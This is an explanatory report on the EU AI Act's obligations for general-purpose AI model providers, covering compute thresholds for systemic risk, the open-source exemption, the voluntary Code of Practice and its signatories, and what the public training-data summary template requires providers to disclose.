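# Duties of general-purpose AI model providers under the EU AI Act: tracing training data, red-team testing and preventing misuse

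## General-purpose AI models and the EU rules for their makers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has documentation and copyright duties, and providers of the most capable models also have safety and security duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises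 these providers.

### How a model is made and sold

A developer begins by collecting data, which for a language model means a very large amount of text. Automated programs called crawlers copy web pages, and the developer adds books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Engineers remove duplicates, spam and some illegal or unwanted material, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

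The next step is pre-training, which starts with a network of numbers, called weights, set to random values. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. Meta repeated this over some 15 trillion tokens to set the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. Developers don't write facts or skills into such a network by hand, and they cannot simply read off from the weights which document a fact or skill came from. Unless records of the data exist before training starts, someone therefore has to reconstruct them afterwards, which is difficult.

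After pre-training, a network continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training makes it better at both. People write examples of good answers, people or other models rank competing answers, and the developer trains the network to produce answers like those ranked highly. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and supply the reward. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

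The developer then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access through an interface (an API) or an app, which lets it watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. Or it can release the model as open-weight by publishing the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and retrain it, even to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, both routes count as placing the model on the market, as does integrating it into an app or a cloud service.

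According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A software firm adds the interface, instructions, access to a client's documents and perhaps the ability to operate other programs, then sells the result as a customer-service agent or a contract-drafting tool. Thousands of such firms, known as downstream providers, build on the same few models.

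This arrangement is the main reason for regulating the maker. A downstream provider that reaches a model through an API sees the model's inputs and outputs. It did not choose the training data, usually cannot inspect them, and cannot remove a dangerous ability from the weights. If the model reproduces a protected novel or gives competent advice on growing a pathogen, every product built on it may have the same fault. A law that addressed only downstream providers would hold thousands of companies responsible for something one company controls. The European Commission gives a similar reason for the information duties, saying that downstream providers need to know a model's capabilities and limitations to meet their own obligations. Those obligations remain necessary because whether a model is good enough to rank job applicants, for example, depends a great deal on the ranking tool, and the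 model's maker may never learn that the tool exists.

### How the rules entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended purpose, with strict rules for uses such as recruitment or border control, and a model with no particular purpose did not fit that scheme well. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI to its negotiating position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and asked for specific duties on the developers of what it called foundation models.

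In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and proposed codes of conduct for developers, at first without sanctions. They had European start-ups in mind, especially Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Supporters of binding rules replied that self-regulation would shift the burden to downstream firms, many of them smaller than the model makers and less able to bear it. The compromise of December 2023 made the duties binding but kept them fairly light for most providers, with heavier duties for a small group of top providers. It kept codes as a way to show compliance with the law.

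### The two tiers

The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and has significant effects on the EU market or society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Every provider (Article 53) | Additional duties for a model with systemic risk (Article 55) |
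|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing |
| Inform downstream providers about the model | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack |

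Providers have to share their technical documentation only when the AI Office requests it, either for itself or for a national authority. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers must give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request. The training summary is the only item in the left-hand column that the Act requires providers to make public.

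Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties and keep the technical documentation available for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

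If an open-source model has a free and open licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, its provider does not have to supply either set of documentation or appoint a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which makes sense because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

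Article 55 requires a provider to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not specify the protocols, how hard testers must try, or what level of risk is too high. Article 53 gives little more detail on copyright. Providers therefore look for specifics in several other documents, which differ in legal force.

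### Which documents bind

The Act binds every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The template for the public summary is, in effect, binding too. The current text of Article 53(1)(d), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to draw up the summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", so they cannot use a format of their own.

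The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, have a weaker status. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act's main concepts, such as who counts as a provider. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company can argue there that the Commission has misread it. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect a dispute.

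The Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), all providers can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to demonstrate compliance with Article 53, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few covered by Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

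An "adequate" code of practice gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard under EU product law. A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers. The Act lets providers rely on codes of practice only until such a standard appears. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, states in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Code's statement of objectives had already acknowledged that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could therefore keep every commitment in the Code and still, at least in principle, breach the Act.

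In practice the Code probably carries more weight than this suggests. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests reflect an expectation that a provider has either signed the Code or complied "with its three chapters another way". On that reading, the Code has become the standard even for companies that never agreed to it.

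### Who signed and who refused

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, the two start-ups at the centre of the 2023 dispute. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

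Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It called the rest of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses its benefit, so xAI has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese makers of some widely used open-weight models, are also missing from the list of signatories.

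Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. They have to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code, they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about them. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

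This gives companies a reason to sign, but a provider with its own mature safety procedures may prefer to defend those and avoid commitments that go beyond the text of the Act. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and existing signatories will have to decide whether to sign each new version.

### Dates

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office offered to work informally with signatories and promised to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026, the same day that new labelling rules took effect (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

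Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's timetable. Llama 3.1 is one such model. So for one more year, the AI Office supervises a market in which providers must publish a summary of the training content for new models but may not yet have to for older competing ones.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

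The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, the products with the strictest requirements, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. It did not delay the rules for model providers. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 53, and Osborne Clarke's comparison shows Articles 51 to 55 intact, including the two tiers, the compute threshold and all the duties. Makers must therefore already supply the information that downstream providers need for their own compliance, although many of the obligations this information should serve are more than a year away.

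Within Chapter V, only Article 56(6) changed. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously, the AI Office and the Board did so together. The Commission also lost its power, never used for the Code, to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure has gone. According to recital 41, this means that providers may rely on a code which the Commission has assessed as adequate. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still lay down common rules that bind everyone if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

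Other amendments affect model providers indirectly, mostly because many of them also sell products. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council made exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts. The AI Office therefore normally supervises a chatbot that a model maker runs on its own model, while a national authority normally supervises a retailer's chatbot on the same model. Another new article lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

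Makers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended to produce such material if that output is foreseeable and reproducible and the seller has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The European Parliament and Council list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and both depend largely on whoever trained the model.

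The legislators also amended Article 25, on the supply chain for high-risk systems. A company that supplies an AI model for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A breach can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The duty applies from December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

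## Which models and companies are covered

A company has duties under Chapter V of the Act only if its model counts as general-purpose. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it gives no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test, which a company can apply before its model is finished.

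### The test for a general-purpose model

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech) or turn text into images or video. This threshold is based on recital 98 of the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters as general. To convert parameters into compute, the Commission estimated that training eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several small models in its earlier sample, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

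A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can still fall outside Chapter V. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it is not covered because it does one narrow job. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs from lyrics. A chess or weather model of that size does not meet the test at all, since it generates none of the listed outputs. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is covered if it is broadly competent. Such cases will probably become more common as training gets cheaper, and the companies concerned won't be able to tell from the threshold that their models are covered.

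### Calculating the compute

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute in operations is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND | Tier |
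|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Example 2 | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |

The first example is 18 times the lower threshold and less than a fifth of the upper one. The second is 2.4 times the upper threshold.

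Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it well inside the lower tier.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. One image model in the European Commission's guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% use, and estimates that training took about 10^23 FLOP. Either method is acceptable if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The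 second example would stay in the upper tier even if the true figure were 30% lower.

For the upper computing threshold, the provider has to count the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data that the public cannot access, including data it discards. If a model writes 100 samples and engineers train on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that only taught the engineers something.

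### Entering the upper tier

Under Article 51, the upper tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that the model will exceed it. Companies allocate computing resources before training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The developer in the second example would therefore report 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and how it arrived at that figure, before it had a model to test. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training can raise it above the threshold.

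With its notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Its best argument is probably that the model is less capable than the leading models, since the Commission accepts that the "most advanced" level rises as models improve. The developer in the second example might well succeed with this argument, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of what Article 55 requires anyway.

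The duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, include the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is only one of seven criteria, so a popular small model does not enter the upper tier automatically. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models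 that act as agents.

A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine.

### Who the provider is, and when a modifier becomes one

A website that hosts someone else's model for download is not the model's provider. If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU, and a customer then builds it into a product for the EU market, the European Commission still regards the developer as the provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. If the developer has excluded it, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

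Companies that retrain someone else's model are far more numerous. The Commission regards such a company as a new provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is retraining that uses one third of the original model's training compute, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the second example. By the 6ND formula, a company would have to train the 200-billion-parameter model on a further 6.7 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, already a large set for a specialised product, would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.005% of the original compute. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

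A company that modifies a model but does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute must use a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the upper tier, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. Both substitutes are stricter than the real thresholds for the two examples. A company modifying the first example would become a provider at 6 × 10^23 FLOP if it knew the original compute, and at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighteenth as much, if it did not.

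A modifier that becomes a provider documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55.

The rule is weak because capability does not closely follow the amount of retraining. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models with fairly small datasets. The significant-change standard could in principle cover such cases, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But a company that has used a thousandth of the original compute has little reason to think the standard applies. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider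 cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a heavy demand on anyone who publishes weights.

### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's strict reading, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires a separate licence above 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the author or share derivatives on the same terms, as well as proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

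The provider must also not make money from access to the model. It breaks this condition if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only on a platform that is paid or carries advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also breaks it, unless the data are used only for the model's security. The provider may charge for optional support. The usage information it publishes with the weights and architecture must cover the model's capabilities and limitations and be enough for others to build on the model.

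The developer in the first example could meet all these conditions by using a permissive licence. It would then be exempt from providing documentation and appointing a representative, but would still need the copyright policy and the public summary. Those two duties remain because people can learn little from published weights about what the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

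The same licence would not exempt the developer in the second example. The legislators granted the exemption because openness supports research and already provides much of the transparency that the documents are meant to secure. Those reasons have little to do with whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, so a provider loses the exemption when its model enters the upper tier, including by designation.

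### Providers outside the EU

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it places a model on the EU market. The representative can be any person or company in the EU that has accepted the mandate. The AI Office can then request documents from someone within the EU. Anyone outside the EU who becomes a provider by modifying a model must also appoint a representative. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the duty would depend mainly on whether its licence and terms met the open-source conditions.

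### When the duties begin and end

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Later fine-tuned versions count as the same model, so the provider updates its existing documentation. For models with systemic risk, the Commission wants risk assessment to continue throughout the model's life. It told Soares, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that these duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

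That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a provider who intends to release a model to show, on release, that it managed the risks during training. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a service for others.

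The end point is also vague because the guidelines do not define retirement. A company can switch off a model that it serves from its own computers. The maker of an open-weight model can stop distributing it, but other people's copies keep running.

Providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They also do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible, or if information about the data is missing or disproportionately difficult to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the public summary. The European Commission applies the later deadline to these models over their whole lifecycle, so a new version built on an old pre-training run seems to benefit too.

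### How good a proxy compute is

The case for counting compute is mostly practical. Developers know the figure before they train a model, when its abilities can't yet be tested. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that pre-training compute fits empirical scaling laws, which describe the regular relationship between compute and performance. The paper recommends counting only pre-training compute, to avoid measuring again after every round of fine-tuning, though it acknowledges that later training can add a great deal of capability. The EU chose a broader count that includes later training, which is harder to track but leaves out less of the compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

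It still misses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the larger model in the second example generated one trillion of the ten trillion tokens used to train the smaller model in the first. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would raise the smaller model's total to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model would not count, because the European Commission excludes the training of parent models.

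The compute a model uses to answer does not count toward the threshold either. A model that reasons at length, or tries a problem fifty times and keeps the best attempt, can solve harder problems than one would expect from its training compute. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. When DeepSeek-V3 appeared, it performed about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks, though it was trained with a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

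The compute threshold also covers models it was not meant for. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers models well behind them.

The Act provides a remedy when the compute threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model, but the remedy for wrongful inclusion works better. The provider of an unremarkable model above the threshold has good reason to ask for an exception. The provider of a dangerous model below it has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model and gather the evidence itself. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which providers to question first, but it is a poor measure of risk and gets worse the longer the threshold stays unchanged.

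### Proposals to change the thresholds

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Under *Article 51*, it must amend the thresholds by delegated act when technical progress requires it, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

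In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). This order is odd, because the criteria matter most for the models a compute threshold misses. By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The European Commission's web page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

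The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August 2026. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, both the second example and Llama 3.1 would lose the presumption of systemic risk. Their providers would then have the additional duties only if other evidence showed that the models had high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designated them. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise at any time.

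## What providers must record and publish about training data

A provider of a general-purpose model must describe its training data to three audiences. It must keep a technical file that the AI Office can request, give downstream providers a shorter account, and publish a summary using the Commission's template. The technical file is the most detailed on most points, but the public summary must name data sources more specifically.

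### The technical file and the information for downstream providers

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical file, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The data section, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page, covers the data's type, provenance (origin), number of data points and main characteristics. The provider must also explain how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The information for downstream providers is much shorter, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists only type, provenance and "curation methodologies" (cleaning, filtering and similar steps).

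| Information about the data | Technical file | Downstream providers | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some sources named |
| How the provider obtained and selected them | Yes | No | In part, mainly for crawled data |
| Cleaning and filtering | Yes | Yes | Only for copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Amount | Number of data points | No | One of three ranges |
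| Checks for bias | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a problem for some downstream providers. A firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants needs to know how the model's maker looked for bias, but Annex XII does not entitle it to that information. The firm can still ask for more information than the annex requires. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must answer such a request within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the firm needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. They may still withhold trade secrets.

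The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, a questionnaire based on the two annexes. Ticks beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. All three may see the type and provenance of the data and how the provider cleaned it. Only the AI Office and national authorities may see how the provider obtained and selected the data, and its explanation of the main design choices in training, for which the Form recommends 200 words. Only the AI Office may see the exact number of parameters. The other two see one of eight ranges, so a model with 200 billion parameters would appear as "100B—500B", although Annex XII requires the number itself.

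The Form's provenance field has six boxes: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. A provider can tick all six without naming any source. The AI Office can request more information, but it must state its legal basis and purpose and limit the request to what its task strictly requires. Signatories must keep each earlier version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, so the AI Office can at least compare what a provider recorded at different times.

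The public summary may be the only account of the training data that the Act requires for open-source models exempt from both sets of documents.

### The template for the public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It leaves out documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. Recital 107 of the Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope "instead of technically detailed", and the template follows that wording closely.

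**General information.** The provider identifies itself and the model, gives the release date, and names any earlier model that this one builds on. It also ticks a size range for each modality, such as text, where the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top range doesn't distinguish a model trained on 11 trillion tokens from one trained on 100 trillion. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

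**Public datasets** are collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, including snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies much of the web. The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in that modality. At most 33 datasets can qualify in any one modality. If a provider uses 5 trillion tokens of public text, for example, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 20 billion tokens and needs only a general description, regardless of how many of the books are under copyright.

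**Private datasets.** The provider states only whether it has licensed data from rightsholders and for which modalities, and does not have to name the rightsholders. For private data from other sources, such as brokers, it names the main datasets if their use is publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.

For crawled websites, the provider must name its crawlers and explain their purpose, how they respond to paywalls and opt-out signals, and when they collected the data. It must also describe the kinds of site crawled and list the most important domains. These requirements cover only what the provider, or someone acting for it, collected. Pages obtained through Common Crawl count as a public dataset, and the provider does not have to list their domains.

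**User data.** The provider answers yes or no to two questions: whether it trained the model on users' exchanges with its AI models, and whether it trained the model on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If either answer is yes, it describes the services in general terms.

If a provider trained its model on synthetic data from another model that is on the market, it must name that model and link to its training data summary. It must describe any other models it used to generate the data, including its own unreleased ones. The Commission added this partly to stop providers from hiding a source by passing it through an intermediate model. A separate section covers all other data, such as scanned books and answers written by paid experts.

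**Processing.** The provider must explain how it removed illegal content and how it respected rights reservations, the opt-outs that rightsholders use to exclude their works from text and data mining. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable, which is often what competitors most want to know.

The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data that change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

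### The 10 per cent rule

Under the template, the provider ranks the domains it crawled by the amount of content taken from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that crawled 2 million domains must list 200,000. A small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000, because 5% would be 100,000. The 1,000-domain limit applies to any small firm that has crawled more than 20,000 domains, which is a small number for a web crawl.

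A few large sites tend to supply much of the text in a web crawl, so a list of the top tenth of sites would probably cover most of the material but omit most of the site owners. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule when the template appeared. Text is hard to compare with video, since a video site can count for more than thousands of newspapers if the provider measures content in bytes. The Commission says only that the list should be representative across modalities. The template also counts names at the level of "example.com", so if a writer's blog is on a hosting platform that appears on the list, the list will show nothing about the blog itself.

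### What a publisher could learn

Suppose a regional newspaper has 50,000 articles online, averaging 800 tokens each, for a total of 40 million tokens. A large provider crawls 2 million domains, including the newspaper's, and trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. The newspaper's entire archive makes up 0.0002% of the training data.

If the site ranks 90,000th by volume, its name appears among the 200,000 on the list. The publisher then knows that the provider used content from its site, which crawler collected it, and in which months. It can search its server logs to see which pages the crawler fetched and check whether the site was refusing crawlers at the time. This information is enough to open licensing talks or consult a lawyer, but it does not show which articles remained after filtering, how often the model processed them during training, or whether the model can reproduce any of them.

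If the site ranks 300,000th, the publisher will not find it on the list but can conclude very little from its absence, because the list omits 1.8 million crawled domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary. If a provider does not answer, the publisher may have to go to court. The Commission points to Article 8 of the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets a judge order disclosure in infringement proceedings.

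The articles may also have come from a public dataset or a data broker. If the provider names a Common Crawl snapshot, the publisher can search for its pages in Common Crawl's public index, though the provider may have filtered them out afterwards. If a data broker supplied the articles in a private archive, the publisher might see only a reference to news text from third parties. If a small firm made the model, the newspaper would appear only if it were among the 1,000 largest sources.

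### How much a summary should reveal

Developers object to fuller lists mainly because they consider training data a trade secret. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Leading companies use similar architectures and can buy similar chips, so the choice of data is one of the few advantages a rival can't easily copy. The Commission accepted much of this argument. It does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and it asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

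The usual reply to the trade-secret objection is that a list of domains reveals only a small part of how a developer built its training data. A competitor would not learn how much text from each site survived filtering or how heavily the developer weighted it, and could crawl most of the same sites itself. The case for secrecy is stronger where a developer found or paid for an unusual source. Companies also have a legal reason to withhold their sources, because a named source can become evidence in a copyright case.

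Rightsholders and researchers want more detail. Open Future, a European think tank, argued in *AI Act training data transparency for GPAI models* (2024) that transparency about sources and datasets is essential for holding AI developers accountable. It had also proposed its own blueprint for the template. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting Open Future's categories of source and its broad view of who has a legitimate interest, which extends beyond copyright to privacy, discrimination and research. But it objects that the Commission replaced precise figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. Researchers cannot use a range that covers all languages together to check whether a model performs badly in Latvian because it saw little Latvian text.

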